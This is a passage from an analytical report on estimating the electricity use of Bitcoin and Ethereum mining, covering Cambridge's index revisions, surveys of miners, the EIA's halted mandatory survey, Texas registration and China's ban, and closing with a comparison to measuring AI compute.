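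The new weights reduce the effect of a price rise but don't remove it. In an example with one model from each of the past five years, the models use 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 J/TH, from newest to oldest. When only the newest three are profitable, the average is 40 J/TH with equal weights and 38 with the new weights. If the price of bitcoin rises enough to make the other two profitable, the equal-weight average rises by 25%, to 50, and the new average rises by 13%, to 43.

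Depreciation schedules are an accounting convention and don't show how many machines of each model miners bought. So two models from the same month get the same weight, even if one sold a hundred times as many units as the other.

### US import records

Cambridge also wanted to know whether hashrate had grown because miners bought new machines or because they switched old ones back on. The old index was based on the assumption that many old machines had come back into use.

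US import records list shipments of mining equipment by weight. Neumueller converted the weight into computing power using the specifications of four recent Canaan models, and found that imports between March 2022 and March 2023 amounted to about 56 EH/s. He divided this by the US share of the network's hashrate, about 38%, to get a worldwide estimate of 147 EH/s. The network's hashrate grew by 131 EH/s over the same period, from 201 to 332.

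The combined hashrate of new machines should be somewhat larger than the growth in total hashrate, because miners also switch machines off. It was 13% larger, which suggests that new machines were enough to explain the increase.

However, the result depends heavily on the US share. Cambridge's latest figure for that share came from January 2022 and covered machines already running, not new purchases. If American miners bought half of all new machines in 2022, the same imports would imply only 112 EH/s worldwide, less than the observed growth. Neumueller calls the method a rough approximation and notes that some machines imported towards the end of the period may not have been running by March 2023.

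The records also cover the wrong period. The old index was least accurate in 2021, when mining was exceptionally profitable, but the records are from 2022, when profits were low and miners had little reason to bring old machines back. The check is also not fully independent of the sales comparison, because both rely on Canaan's machines.

### What the revision changed

Cambridge published the revised index on 31 August 2023 and recalculated earlier years.

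| Year | Old estimate, TWh | Revised estimate, TWh | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 104.0 | 89.0 | −14% |
| 2022 | 105.3 | 95.5 | −9% |
| 2023, to 15 August | 75.7 | 70.4 | −7% |

The revision lowered the assumed fleet's average energy use for 2021 from 74.2 to 63.6 J/TH, also a 14% drop. Almost all of the 15 TWh reduction therefore came from assuming more efficient machines. Estimates for years before 2021 barely changed.

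Cambridge's correction to its Bitcoin electricity index led the bank JPMorgan to cut its estimate of the cost of producing one bitcoin from $21,000 to $18,000, according to Blockworks' *Why did Cambridge revise its bitcoin electricity consumption index?*

### Reading machine types from the blockchain

One way of identifying mining machines requires no disclosure from miners. Each block contains the winning number that a miner's machine found, called the nonce. Machine models differ in how they search the possible numbers, so some find winning nonces in certain ranges more often than in others, which creates a pattern over thousands of blocks.

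Suppose one model of mining machine never tries a particular quarter of the possible nonces, and all other machines search evenly. If that model did none of the mining, about 25% of winning nonces would fall in that quarter. If it did 40% of the mining, the other 60% of the hashrate would produce all the winning nonces there, and the share would drop to 15%. An analyst who saw 15% could work backwards to 40%. A month has about 4,300 blocks, so chance would typically shift this estimate by about two percentage points. The real problem is harder because many models run at once and their patterns overlap.

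Coin Metrics, a company that sells cryptocurrency data, used this method to estimate the market share of every major machine. *The Signal & The Nonce* describes how the company combined patterns in the blockchain with data from real machines. Its estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use for May 2023 was 16% below Cambridge's, which then still used the old weights.

The method can detect patterns of use that a machine's age does not predict. No BS Bitcoin's *Tracing ASIC Fingerprints to Reshape Our Understanding of Bitcoin Mining* quotes the paper on the "surprising resilience" of the Antminer S9, which came out in 2016 and had only recently become too rare to detect. The same passage contrasts it with the S17, a later model that disappeared quickly because many units had a design flaw. The revised Cambridge index misjudges both models, since it gives the S9 no weight after five years and keeps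 counting the S17.

Cambridge had tried an earlier version of the nonce method. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Change Log*, Cambridge added Coin Metrics' estimates for two old Bitmain models, the S7 and the S9, in July 2021 and removed them in May 2022. The estimates had begun to look too high for the number of these machines still running. This could happen if, for example, a newer machine left a similar pattern and the method counted it as an S9. Cambridge applied both changes to past years as well, so its historical figures changed twice in ten months, though it kept the earlier estimates available for download.

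Knowing a mining machine's model still leaves some uncertainty about its power use, because miners can install software that changes the machine's speed and voltage. In Cambridge's survey, only 44.4% of the hashrate ran on the manufacturer's software. That figure comes from just 31 firms, but it suggests that many machines do not run at the efficiency in the manufacturer's specifications.

### Asking the miners

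Between June and September 2024, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed mining firms, which knew what machines they had. For the firms that answered, their own figures replaced a model of the fleet. The survey produced estimates of 28.2 J/TH for average efficiency and about 138 TWh for total electricity use.

Cambridge's survey was careful by the standards of the field. Cambridge checked the firms' details against public registers and sent each firm a personal link to the questionnaire. It asked firms about odd answers and dropped figures that remained unclear. But the firms chose whether to take part, and Cambridge recruited them partly through the Bitcoin Mining Council, an industry group, and through messaging apps and social media. Of the 97 companies that registered, 49 finished. Those that dropped out most often said the questionnaire was too long and detailed.

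The sample was also geographically lopsided. US sites accounted for 75.4% of the reported activity, although Cambridge cites another estimate that puts the US share at 36%. The survey collected no hashrate data from China, where some reports say a meaningful amount of mining continues. Cambridge also thinks its figure of about 2% for Russia is too low.

This matters most for emissions, which depend on where the miners are. Cambridge's index, which still assigned electricity to countries using mining pools' location data from January 2022, estimated 69.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Using the energy sources that the surveyed firms reported, Cambridge got 39.8 million, which is 43% lower, although the two calculations agree on the amount of electricity to within 1%. More recent data probably account for much of the difference, but the survey's lack of miners in coal-burning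 regions might too.

In 2026 Neumueller presented preliminary results from a second survey, covering a little more than half of the network's hashrate. The Energy Mag reported a total of about 190 TWh a year for December 2025, and a rise in the share of low-carbon electricity from 52.4% to 59.4%. Neumueller linked the increase in hydropower partly to better coverage of countries such as Ethiopia. Some of the change therefore reflects which miners responded, which could also explain some of the improvement in efficiency between the two surveys. Neumueller expected to publish the full report later in 2026.

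Survey figures also go out of date. The first survey described 30 June 2024, about ten weeks after the reward for each block had halved. Cambridge's index fell from about 180 TWh in March to 137 by the survey date, then rose to 183 by the end of December, so the survey measured a low point. More than two years after the survey date, van Rooyen (2026), in *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?*, still gave 138 TWh as the current figure and wrote that it had barely moved in years. Cambridge's preliminary figure for nine months before that article was more than a third higher.

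### Does the revised index still run high?

Before the 2023 revision, some people in the mining industry had argued that Cambridge's estimates were much too high. Batcoinz's *Improving Our Estimate of Bitcoin Energy Consumption* (2023), published on a website that argues in favour of mining, compared Cambridge's index with estimates from a listed mining company, an independent researcher and two firms that trade mining machines. It concluded that Cambridge's figures were between 23.7% and 37.1% higher than these estimates, which means the estimates were between 19% and 27% lower than Cambridge's figures.

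Batcoinz also objected to how the index models when old machines run. Many miners now buy electricity at wholesale prices that change through the day, notably in Texas, where the price is below zero about 5% of the time. Batcoinz argued that old machines run when power is cheap, and that the price of bitcoin matters less. The index assumes a constant 5 cents per kWh, so it cannot represent this. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't by itself show that the index is too high, because inefficient machines rejoin the network when power is cheap.

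The revision narrowed the gap between the index and other estimates. In early June 2023 the old index implied a fleet efficiency of 37.7 J/TH, and the revised index gives 34.5 for the end of that month. Blockware, one of the two trading firms, had estimated 32.2 J/TH in April, 7% below the revised figure. The revision would also have closed about half of Coin Metrics' 16% gap. A critic could still say that the index was too high in 2023, but by much less than before.

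Blockware's number also rests on assumptions. It started from an estimate that S9s supplied 40 of the network's 200 EH/s in April 2022, then assumed that 82.5% of those machines shut down over the following year and that a quarter of the ones that shut down moved to places with cheaper electricity. This left about 15 EH/s of S9s in a network of 340, which accounted for more than 4 of the 32.2 J/TH. A modest change in those percentages would noticeably change the result.

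Surveys of operators suggest the opposite. The Bitcoin Mining Council published its own surveys in 2022 and 2023, and Cambridge compared them with its revised index.

| Date | Operators' surveys, J/TH | Revised index, J/TH |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 40.6 (Bitcoin Mining Council) | 41.8 |
| June 2023 | 36.9 (Bitcoin Mining Council) | 34.5 |
| June 2024 | 28.2 (Cambridge) | 25.3 |

The index assumed slightly less efficient machines than operators reported in 2022, and more efficient ones in 2023 and 2024. If the surveys are right, the machines it assumed were about 10% too efficient by mid-2024. Although an industry group has an incentive to report efficient machines, the Council's figure for June 2023 implied less efficient ones than Cambridge's figure or Blockware's from two months earlier.

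The direction of the error probably depends on how profitable mining is. Cambridge says its model tends to assume slightly less efficient machines than surveys find when mining is very profitable, and more efficient ones when it is not. The revised index is probably still too high for the 2021 boom, since it shows the fleet's efficiency worsening from about 50 to nearly 70 J/TH between October 2020 and February 2021.

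Real fleets can hardly change that fast. To produce the change by switching on extra S9s, which use 98 J/TH, miners would have had to increase the network's hashrate by about 71% in four months. It grew by 47% in all of 2020 and by 18% in all of 2021. Only machines far less efficient than the S9 could have produced the same change with a smaller increase, and it is hard to believe that enough of them were still around. Bitcoin's consumption in 2021 was therefore probably below the revised 89 TWh, though nobody has the data to say by how much.

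### Why the disagreement is not resolved

Estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use are much closer than they were, but the disagreement is not resolved. In January 2018 Digiconomist's figure was more than twice Bevand's. By mid-2024 Cambridge's index and its survey differed by about 11% when overhead was treated the same way in both. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance says that nobody can determine the network's actual power demand. No one has added up meter readings for all the mining sites, or even for a random sample of them.

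The estimates also share some of their data. The index relies on manufacturers' specifications, which Cambridge adjusts with advice from experts. Identifying machines from nonces gives a list of models, and converting that list into electricity use requires similar figures. Some of the surveyed firms may also have answered from specifications, since nobody asked them for meter readings. If machines in the field use 5% more power than the specifications suggest, all of these estimates could be too low and still agree with one another.

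The surveyed firms ran 48% of the hashrate in June 2024, so the estimate of total consumption depends on the machines used by the miners who did not answer. If those machines averaged 35 J/TH, the network consumed about 155 TWh a year before overhead, compared with about 122 TWh if they averaged 22 J/TH. The higher figure is more plausible. Cambridge suggests that old machines survive where electricity is exceptionally cheap, and the survey probably missed many miners in such places. Cambridge could not compel miners to answer, although the US government had tried to compel those in its own country earlier that year.

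## What happened when governments demanded data from miners or banned them?

In early 2024, a few months before Cambridge ran its voluntary survey, the US Department of Energy's statistical agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), sent 82 mining companies a mandatory questionnaire about their electricity use. A court stopped it within a month, and EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had received. Texas had passed a law requiring miners to register in 2023, with the industry's support. China banned mining in 2021, and the main map of where miners operated became unreliable just as researchers most needed it.

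### What EIA knew before it asked

EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) gives a top-down estimate of 25 to 91 TWh for US Bitcoin mining in 2023, or 0.6% to 2.3% of US electricity use. EIA multiplied Cambridge's range for Bitcoin's worldwide use that year, 67 to 240 TWh, by 38%, the US share on Cambridge's mining map for January 2022. The upper figure comes from Cambridge's worst case. Cambridge's best guess of 120 TWh would have given about 1.2%.

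EIA also built a bottom-up estimate from trade publications, company reports, news articles and miners' replies to letters from members of Congress. It found 137 mining sites and maximum power figures for 101 of them, totaling 10,275 MW. Those 101 sites would use about 70 TWh a year if they ran at 80% of their maximum on average, a rate EIA based on information from a few of them.

Much of the gap between that and the 46 TWh or so implied by Cambridge's best guess comes from the dates. EIA's list described the start of 2024, while Cambridge's figure covered all of 2023, when the network was smaller. Cambridge's best guess for the end of January 2024 was 19.0 GW worldwide, and 38% of that is 7.2 GW. EIA's sites at 80% would draw 8.2 GW, which is 14% more. The two methods agreed fairly well, although 36 sites had no power figure and nobody had metered the rest.

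### The emergency survey

In a new questionnaire, Form EIA-862, EIA asked each company for monthly figures on each of its sites. These covered the site's electricity use, the share that went to mining, the electricity supplier, and the number, age, electrical load and hashrate of the machines. With electricity and hashrate for the same site, EIA could have calculated fleet efficiency from machines in operation, which is close to what Koomey had asked for in 2019.

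The survey would still not have produced a national total. EIA wrote in the second part of its *Supporting Statement* that it did not know what share of US mining the 82 companies represented. The 25 largest had about 95% of the capacity that EIA had already found. EIA therefore planned to describe the companies that answered without extrapolating from them.

EIA made the mining survey mandatory under a 1974 energy law that requires major energy users to provide information, with civil penalties of up to $12,937 a day. The first part of EIA's *Supporting Statement* calls an earlier attempt to survey data centres voluntarily "ineffective". Bitcoin Magazine, which opposed the mining survey, reports that 26% of the 50 data centres in a previous EIA survey responded.

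The power to demand answers was not enough, because the Paperwork Reduction Act also requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it sends out a questionnaire like this one. Normally the agency must first publish the proposal and take comments for 60 days. It can skip that step in an emergency, for instance if waiting is reasonably likely to cause public harm.

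EIA asked for emergency approval on 24 January 2024 and got it two days later. In its request, *Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities* (2024), EIA said that the price of bitcoin had risen by about 50% in three months, which would encourage more mining, and that a cold snap was straining the grid. It cited Plattsburgh, New York, where mining had pushed up electricity prices in 2018, but conceded that it could not "quantitatively assess the likelihood of public harm". The request put mining at "as much as 2.2%" of US electricity use and left out the low end of the range, which EIA published a week later.

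EIA had run emergency surveys before, such as one to check petrol supplies around New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. A hurricane leaves an agency no time to consult, but mining had been growing in the United States for years. EIA also published a notice on 9 February proposing to run the same form for another three years (EIA, 2024).

### The lawsuit and the settlement

Riot Platforms, a listed mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued on 22 February, the day before the first answers were due. Their *Verified Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) argued that there was no emergency. The energy secretary had told the Senate in April 2023 that a mandatory survey might come "sometime in 2024", which suggested little urgency. The plaintiffs added that miners often switch off in cold weather because power is expensive then. They also pointed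 out that OMB had approved the survey for 189 days, although the law allows 180 for an emergency collection and OMB's own regulation allows 90.

EIA had estimated that the form would take half an hour a month, but Riot said its staff had already spent more than 40 hours on the first one.

The judge granted a temporary restraining order the next day. *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2024) called the half-hour estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading" and held that EIA's reasons for an emergency probably fell far short of what the law required. EIA had offered to delay enforcement until 25 March, but the judge thought companies would still face the threat of penalties and the cost of complying.

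EIA withdrew the survey on 26 February, and the parties settled on 1 March. In the *Notice of Agreement* (2024), EIA promised to destroy any answers it had received or might still receive, and to give new notice and allow 60 days for comments before any new mining survey. The government paid the plaintiffs $2,199.45 for their legal costs and admitted no wrongdoing. The plaintiffs kept the right to challenge any future survey.

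The settlement left EIA's authority unresolved. The plaintiffs had argued that the 1974 law covers energy consumption but not proprietary details. The judge didn't need to decide this, because the weak case for an emergency was enough to justify the order. If EIA had gone through the ordinary process, a court might have had to decide whether the agency can ask a company how many machines it owns and how old they are. A survey limited to electricity use would have been easier to defend, but researchers would have learned much less from it about fleet efficiency.

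### Who would have seen the answers

The complaint's strongest argument was mainly about confidentiality rather than the emergency. The form protected only contact names and any electricity bills companies chose to attach. According to the complaint, EIA warned on the form that it could release everything else "in company identifiable form". The plaintiffs argued that competitors could work out how a company ran its business from a site's number of machines, hashrate and electricity use.

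EIA had told OMB that it planned to publish mostly totals and averages for states and for the whole group. But it reserved the right to publish the electricity use and location of individual sites in areas with a lot of mining. It could also pass companies' answers to Congress and other federal agencies, which could use them for regulation or law enforcement. Companies therefore had to judge the form by what EIA was allowed to do with their answers.

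Riot already published monthly updates on its production and operations, so some of the information was less secret than the complaint suggested. Private companies and those with unusually cheap power contracts had more to lose from disclosure. The judge listed disclosure among the harms the plaintiffs alleged but based the order on the cost of complying and the threat of penalties, so the confidentiality argument remains untested.

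Politics made the companies more suspicious, and they had reason to fear that their answers would help justify restrictions on them. A 2022 White House statement, quoted in the complaint, had raised the possibility of limiting or eliminating energy-intensive mining. Several senators who wanted the survey also wanted federal action against the industry's emissions. Rowe (2024), in *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*, reported that the plaintiffs accused EIA of giving in to political pressure.

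Supporters of the survey thought the industry was using procedural objections to avoid reporting its energy use. Sierra Club (2024), an environmental organisation whose lawyers filed a brief in the case, said that mining had no reporting standards and that grid operators and regulators lacked the information to plan for it. It said new mines had added nearly as much demand to the Texas grid in 2023 as the city of Austin. In the same statement, Thom Cmar, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, argued that EIA clearly had the authority, that the burden was minimal and that the lawsuit was "just about timing and process". Earthjustice's *Cryptocurrency Miners Need to Report their Energy Use* added that mining had already threatened grid stability and caused price spikes in several places.

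Cmar was largely right about the lawsuit, since the settlement allowed EIA to try again. It is hard to call Riot's 40 hours a minimal burden, though some of that time would have gone to one-off work to set up the reporting. US sites accounted for most of the activity in Cambridge's voluntary survey a few months later, so American miners were not opposed to disclosure in general.

### What EIA has collected since

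After the settlement, EIA said it hoped to work with miners as it did with other industries, Fortune (2024) reported. Utility Dive reported later that year that the agency would soon publish a notice for a new survey. At a public session on the plan, EIA adviser Stephen Harvey said that the agency's surveys were usually not very controversial but that this one might be, according to Inside Climate News' *US Government Launches New Attempt to Gather Data on Electricity Usage of Bitcoin Mining*. Margot Paez of the Bitcoin Policy Institute suggested that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory could collect the data and remove companies' names before EIA saw them, CryptoSlate reported. That would have addressed much of the objection about confidentiality.

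EIA does not appear to have sent miners another mandatory form. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still using EIA's list of sites from January 2024, and it listed better counting of mines as an option for the federal government. In November 2026 EIA proposed an annual survey of every US data centre of 1 MW or more, but it has not made clear whether the survey would include mines.

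The proposal avoids two of the problems of 2024. EIA is taking comments first and would publish the results only as totals, under a 2018 law on the confidentiality of statistics. Its estimate of the work involved is also more realistic. The figures in Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) come to about 8.7 hours per response, 17 times the estimate for the mining form. The emergency route in 2024 would have saved EIA a few months, but more than two and a half years later the agency apparently still has no mandatory data from miners.

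### Registration in Texas

A 2023 Texas law, SB 1929, requires mines with more than 75 MW of capacity to register and share data with the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). The state's utility regulator adopted the detailed rule in November 2024. It requires mines to report their location, owner and expected demand, with penalties of up to $25,000 a day, about twice the maximum in the federal survey.

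The Texas Blockchain Council, which fought the federal survey, described the Texas law in its complaint as the product of a partnership with miners. The state's data went to the grid operator, ERCOT, which needed them for planning. Miners depend on ERCOT for their grid connection, and many also earn money from its programmes for customers that cut their use when power is scarce. Miners have to identify themselves to join these programmes. The federal survey offered companies nothing in return for the work and risk of responding.

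A threshold of 75 MW leaves out many mines but probably not much of the electricity. The 101 sites for which EIA had figures averaged 102 MW. At the average efficiency in Cambridge's 2024 survey, a 75 MW mine would run about 2.7 EH/s, or half a percent of the Bitcoin network's hashrate at the time.

Texas has produced useful information about large users of electricity, though much of the public data does not separate mines from other sites. Operators in ERCOT's programme for large flexible customers must tell the state their expected power demand over the next five years. The operators of two mines at Rockdale each reported up to 500 MW, which together equals about a tenth of all the mining capacity that EIA had identified in the country. These figures are forecasts of demand rather than measurements of consumption, and not all planned mines had cleared ERCOT's review. According to figures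 that EIA quoted, ERCOT had requests to connect 41 GW of new mines but had approved planning studies for only 9 GW.

ERCOT can also see how these customers behave. The complaint used ERCOT's data from a winter storm in December 2022, when large flexible customers cut their use as prices peaked, to argue that mines help the grid. The Sierra Club said ERCOT had warned that it had little insight into miners' forecasts and that miners did not respond consistently to requests to switch off. Both could be true, because metering a mine's use in one storm doesn't establish what it will do in the next.

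### How Cambridge located miners

China provides the best evidence of how reliable data about miners are when miners have a reason to hide. In May 2021 the Chinese government called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and over the following weeks provinces ordered mines to close. In September the central bank declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal.

The blockchain shows how much hashing miners do but not where they do it, so Cambridge's mining map relied on data from mining pools. A pool can see the internet address from which a member's machines connect, and that address usually indicates a country. Several pools gave Cambridge their hashrate by country. Cambridge added up the figures and assumed that the rest of the network had the same mix of countries.

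This was better than using the pool's own address, as Mora and colleagues had done, but the participating pools covered only about a third of the network, and several were Chinese, so their members may not have been typical. Miners could also connect through a proxy server in another country, and the map would then count their hashrate there. Cambridge warned that its figures for Germany and Ireland were probably too high for this reason, since it knew of no large mines in either country.

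### What the map showed for China

Cambridge's map put China's share of the world's hashrate at about three-quarters in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021, just before the crackdown. It showed zero for July and August 2021, then about 22% for September, which made China the second-largest mining country. The share was still 21% in December.

The reported zero was partly right. The whole network's hashrate fell by more than half in mid-2021, and miners cannot fake that figure by using a proxy, so a great many Chinese machines did stop. But China's 22% share of the network in September was roughly 30 EH/s, the output of about two million Antminer S9s. Chinese mining is unlikely to have grown from nothing to that size in a month while the government was still tightening its ban.

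Cambridge's explanation was that some miners had kept running and connected through foreign proxies until they felt safe enough to use Chinese ones again. If so, the September figure reflected a change in how miners connected as well as any machines that had restarted. The map cannot separate the two, so nobody knows how much mining went on in China in July and August, though it was probably well above zero and well below 46%.

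Texas encouraged miners to identify themselves by threatening to fine those who failed to register, while China gave them a reason to hide because they could lose their whole business if the authorities found them. The map depended on signals that miners controlled, so it became less accurate when Chinese miners hid. So did any estimate that depends on location, such as the network's carbon emissions or one country's electricity use. The total hashrate remained accurate because miners can't earn bitcoin without adding to it.

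### Where the mining went

The ban shrank the network only briefly. The hashrate collapsed in the summer of 2021 but ended the year 18% higher than it started.

The United States gained the most, although the map exaggerated how fast. The US share rose from about 17% in April to 35% in August. Most of that increase would have appeared even if no machines had moved to America, because removing China's 46% from the total turned a 17% share into 31%. Any Chinese miners who connected through American proxies would have raised the US share further.

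The US share of mining did grow over the longer term. Cambridge's map put it at 3.4% in January 2020 and 37.8% two years later, and EIA attributed much of the recent growth to miners leaving China. EIA's list of sites provides a rough check that doesn't depend on internet addresses. At 80% of capacity, those sites would use 8.2 GW, about 43% of Cambridge's worldwide figure for January 2024, which is not far from the map's 38%.

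Some of the new miners appeared in data that EIA already collected for another purpose. US power plants have to report how much electricity they generate and how much they use on site. EIA knew from press articles and company reports that miners had set up at five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania. Generation at those plants rose sharply from 2021, and so did the share used on site. EIA could see this without asking the miners, but only because they were next to power plants and press articles or company reports had already mentioned them.

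Miners can move quickly because their machines are small and fit in shipping containers, though building a large site still takes a year or more. Kazakhstan had 13% of the network in December 2021, according to Cambridge figures quoted by the Congressional Research Service, and then restricted mining over worries about its power supply. In Cambridge's 2024 survey, Kazakhstan accounted for 2.6% of the electricity that companies reported using. Some of that drop probably reflects miners leaving, but most of the survey's answers came from North America, and miners in Kazakhstan who were avoiding the new restrictions had little reason to take part.

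## Does AI share the features that made mining measurable?

By mid-2024, two methods of estimating Bitcoin's electricity use agreed to within about 11%, even though no government had a list of the machines. Whether outsiders could measure AI compute equally well depends on how far AI shares the features that made mining easier to measure. The blockchain shows how much hashing miners do. Mining ASICs do only one job, and their makers publish their efficiency. Miners also tend to switch off machines that lose money, which limits how inefficient the fleet can be.

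A regulator would have fewer firms to ask about AI than about mining, because a few firms develop the most advanced AI and a few others supply the chips, while mining is spread over many operators. But AI developers treat their compute figures as commercial secrets, whereas most miners had little to gain by misstating theirs.

Ethereum falls between Bitcoin and AI. Until September 2022 it had a public hashrate, as Bitcoin does, but its miners mostly used the kind of general-purpose chips that AI developers use.

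### How McDonald estimated Ethereum's electricity use

Ethereum's designers chose a memory-intensive hash function, which removed most of the advantage of specialised chips. Miners therefore relied on graphics processing units (GPUs), which gamers also buy. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least 10% of all GPUs produced between October 2020 and March 2022.

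The artist and programmer Kyle McDonald (2022), in *Ethereum Emissions*, estimated the network's power use from the bottom up:

power = hashrate × computer overhead × site overhead × grid loss ÷ (hashing efficiency × power-supply efficiency)

Hashing efficiency is measured in megahashes (millions of hashes) per second per watt, so higher is better. The other terms cover the rest of the computer (3%), cooling and lighting (10%), losses on power lines (6%) and the power supply, which delivers 90% of the power it draws. Together they add about a third to the GPUs' power draw. On 14 September 2022 the hashrate was about 871 TH/s. At 0.48 megahashes per second per watt, the GPUs alone needed about 1.8 GW, and the other terms bring the total to about 2.4 GW. McDonald's published figure was 2.44 GW, or 21.42 TWh a year.

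The 0.48 was the hardest number to find. McDonald fitted a trend through more than 500 published benchmarks of mining hardware and the medians of over 9,000 results that miners had submitted to a website. The trend rose from 0.17 at Ethereum's launch in 2015 to 0.48 in September 2022.

He then looked for evidence of what hardware miners used. At one mining pool, about 8,000 of the 200,000 names miners had given their computers included a hardware model, such as "moneta_3060Ti_1". Weighted by hashrate, those computers averaged 0.38 in late 2021. Statistics from a mining software company gave 0.34 for the same period. Both figures are below his trend, and he thought the samples might miss the largest and most efficient sites. If the whole fleet had still averaged 0.38 in September 2022, his estimate would have been about 27 TWh.

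### Comparing the estimates

| Date or period | McDonald, TWh | Cambridge, TWh | Digiconomist, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.9 | – | 20.8 |
| 27 March 2020, annualised | 5.6 | – | 7.64 |
| 14 September 2022, annualised | 21.42 | 21.41 | 77.77 |
| Launch in 2015 to September 2022, total | 60 | 58.26 | – |

The Cambridge figures come from Neumueller's *Blockchain sustainability beyond Bitcoin*. They match McDonald's in September 2022 partly by luck and partly because Cambridge borrowed some of his assumptions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance assumed an equal mix of the GPUs and ASICs that were profitable at 10 cents per kWh, and adopted McDonald's allowances for power supplies and other computer parts. Its published method doesn't include grid loss, and without grid loss McDonald's figure would be about 20.2 TWh, 6% below Cambridge's. The two estimates would still be close,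 but they use the same hashrate and share several assumptions.

Digiconomist's figure was more than three and a half times as high. *The Merge* (2022), a Crypto Carbon Ratings Institute (CCRI) report that the Ethereum software company ConsenSys paid for, traces the difference to the revenue method. By early September 2022, de Vries assumed that miners spent almost all their revenue on electricity, at 10 cents per kWh. At that price, their revenue of about $22.1 million a day would buy 9.21 GW. Digiconomist's estimate of 8.88 GW is 96% of that. *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability* (de Vries, 2022) describes that estimate as roughly the most that miners could have afforded.

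For the network to use 8.88 GW at that hashrate, allowing for McDonald's overheads, the average GPU would have needed an efficiency of about 0.13, worse than typical hardware in 2015. Many of those old cards no longer had enough memory to mine Ethereum. Digiconomist's figure was therefore an upper bound, too high to be a best estimate.

The profitability test did little to narrow the range either. At September 2022 revenues and 10 cents per kWh, a machine needed an efficiency of just 0.095 to cover its electricity cost, and almost every GPU with enough memory met that threshold. By McDonald's estimate, electricity took only about a quarter of miners' revenue, so miners could run a lot of inefficient hardware without losing money. Assuming that miners avoid losses helps narrow the range only when margins are thin.

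### What sales figures could not show

Canaan's sales figures helped Cambridge correct its Bitcoin index because people buy Canaan's machines only to mine. Nvidia's sales figures were much less useful for Ethereum because a gamer and a miner might buy the same card.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined this problem in a case about Nvidia's 2017 accounts. The price of Ethereum's currency rose from under $10 to nearly $800 that year, and Nvidia's gaming revenue grew 52% and 25% year over year in two successive quarters. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), the company could not track which gaming cards went to miners, but its staff estimated that mining was a significant factor in the growth. Nvidia did not tell investors this, and it paid $5.5 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

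Nvidia also sold chips made specially for mining and reported those sales. McDonald calculated that $526 million of these chips would supply about 28 TH/s, only 3% of Ethereum's final hashrate. The remaining miners were mostly invisible in the company's accounts. In August 2022, Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* still described "limited visibility" into mining's effect on GPU demand, and the company could not determine how much of a 44% quarterly fall in gaming revenue came from miners buying less.

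The shared hardware made other terms uncertain too. A hobbyist with one card in an ordinary computer might use more than twice the card's own power, while a professional with eight cards in one machine used only about 1% more than the cards themselves. Miners also changed their cards' speed and voltage. Nobody knew how many had bought the Jasminer X4, a late Ethereum ASIC more than five times as efficient as the best GPUs. De Vries calculated that the network would have needed only 418 MW if everyone had used it, so the possible range was 418 MW to 9.21 GW, a factor of 22.

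### What the Merge did to electricity use and to the chips

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake in a change called the Merge. Participants now pledge coins as collateral, and their chance of adding a block depends on how many they pledge, so faster computers bring no advantage. Neumueller estimated that Ethereum's power demand fell by 99.99%, from 2.44 GW to 224 kW. De Vries, allowing for uncertainty in the figures from before and after the change, estimated a cut of at least 99.84%.

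But the GPUs could still mine other currencies. Kiffer and colleagues converted those networks' hashrates into Ethereum's terms and found that, at the peak, at least 41% of Ethereum's hashrate had moved to them. More than five months later, at least 12% was still there. If those cards were as efficient as the average before the Merge, they were using roughly 0.3 GW, more than a thousand times what Ethereum now needed. Electricity use across all mining therefore fell by less than Ethereum's did.

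It also shows how well the switch-off rule works. Revenue per unit of hashing fell by 87.7%, and most miners left. On Ethereum Classic, the largest of the alternatives, revenue settled at $0.002 to $0.003 a day per megahash per second. A card with an efficiency of 0.48 would have broken even at 3.5 to 5 cents per kWh, not counting cooling. Those who stayed had cheap power or were mining at a loss. Kiffer and colleagues found forum posts from miners who carried on out of conviction, to speculate on prices or to heat their homes.

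Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, switched their GPUs to AI and other heavy computing. Many other cards appeared on the second-hand market. De Vries noted that nobody can trace former mining cards to their new uses, and that Bitcoin miners may have filled some of the vacated data-centre space, so the worldwide saving in electricity is highly uncertain.

### AI has no public count

Miners earn money only for work that shows up on the blockchain, whereas a developer who trains a model ends up with a private file and doesn't need to prove to anyone how many operations went into it.

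Outsiders therefore count chips. Epoch AI combines Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and capital spending figures, then adjusts the results by judgement. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the worldwide total in January. That total measures capacity, including chips that are idle or still in a warehouse, whereas Bitcoin's hashrate measures work done.

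A better worldwide total would also be of limited use to a regulator, who wants to know about one training run. Some laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, about 29,000 H100s could perform that much computation in 100 days. That is 0.2% of a world total of 15 million, so a 1% error in the total would be about five times the number of chips in the run.

### AI chips do many jobs

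Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that developers use their chips for research, for training and to run finished models. Not knowing how the chips are divided among these uses is a more serious problem than the one Ethereum posed. Researchers didn't know which GPUs were mining, but they could tell from the hashrate how much mining was being done, so only the efficiency was in doubt. With AI, the compute estimate itself depends on what the chips are doing. A training run that takes half of a developer's chips uses two and a half times as much compute as one that takes a fifth of them for the same time.

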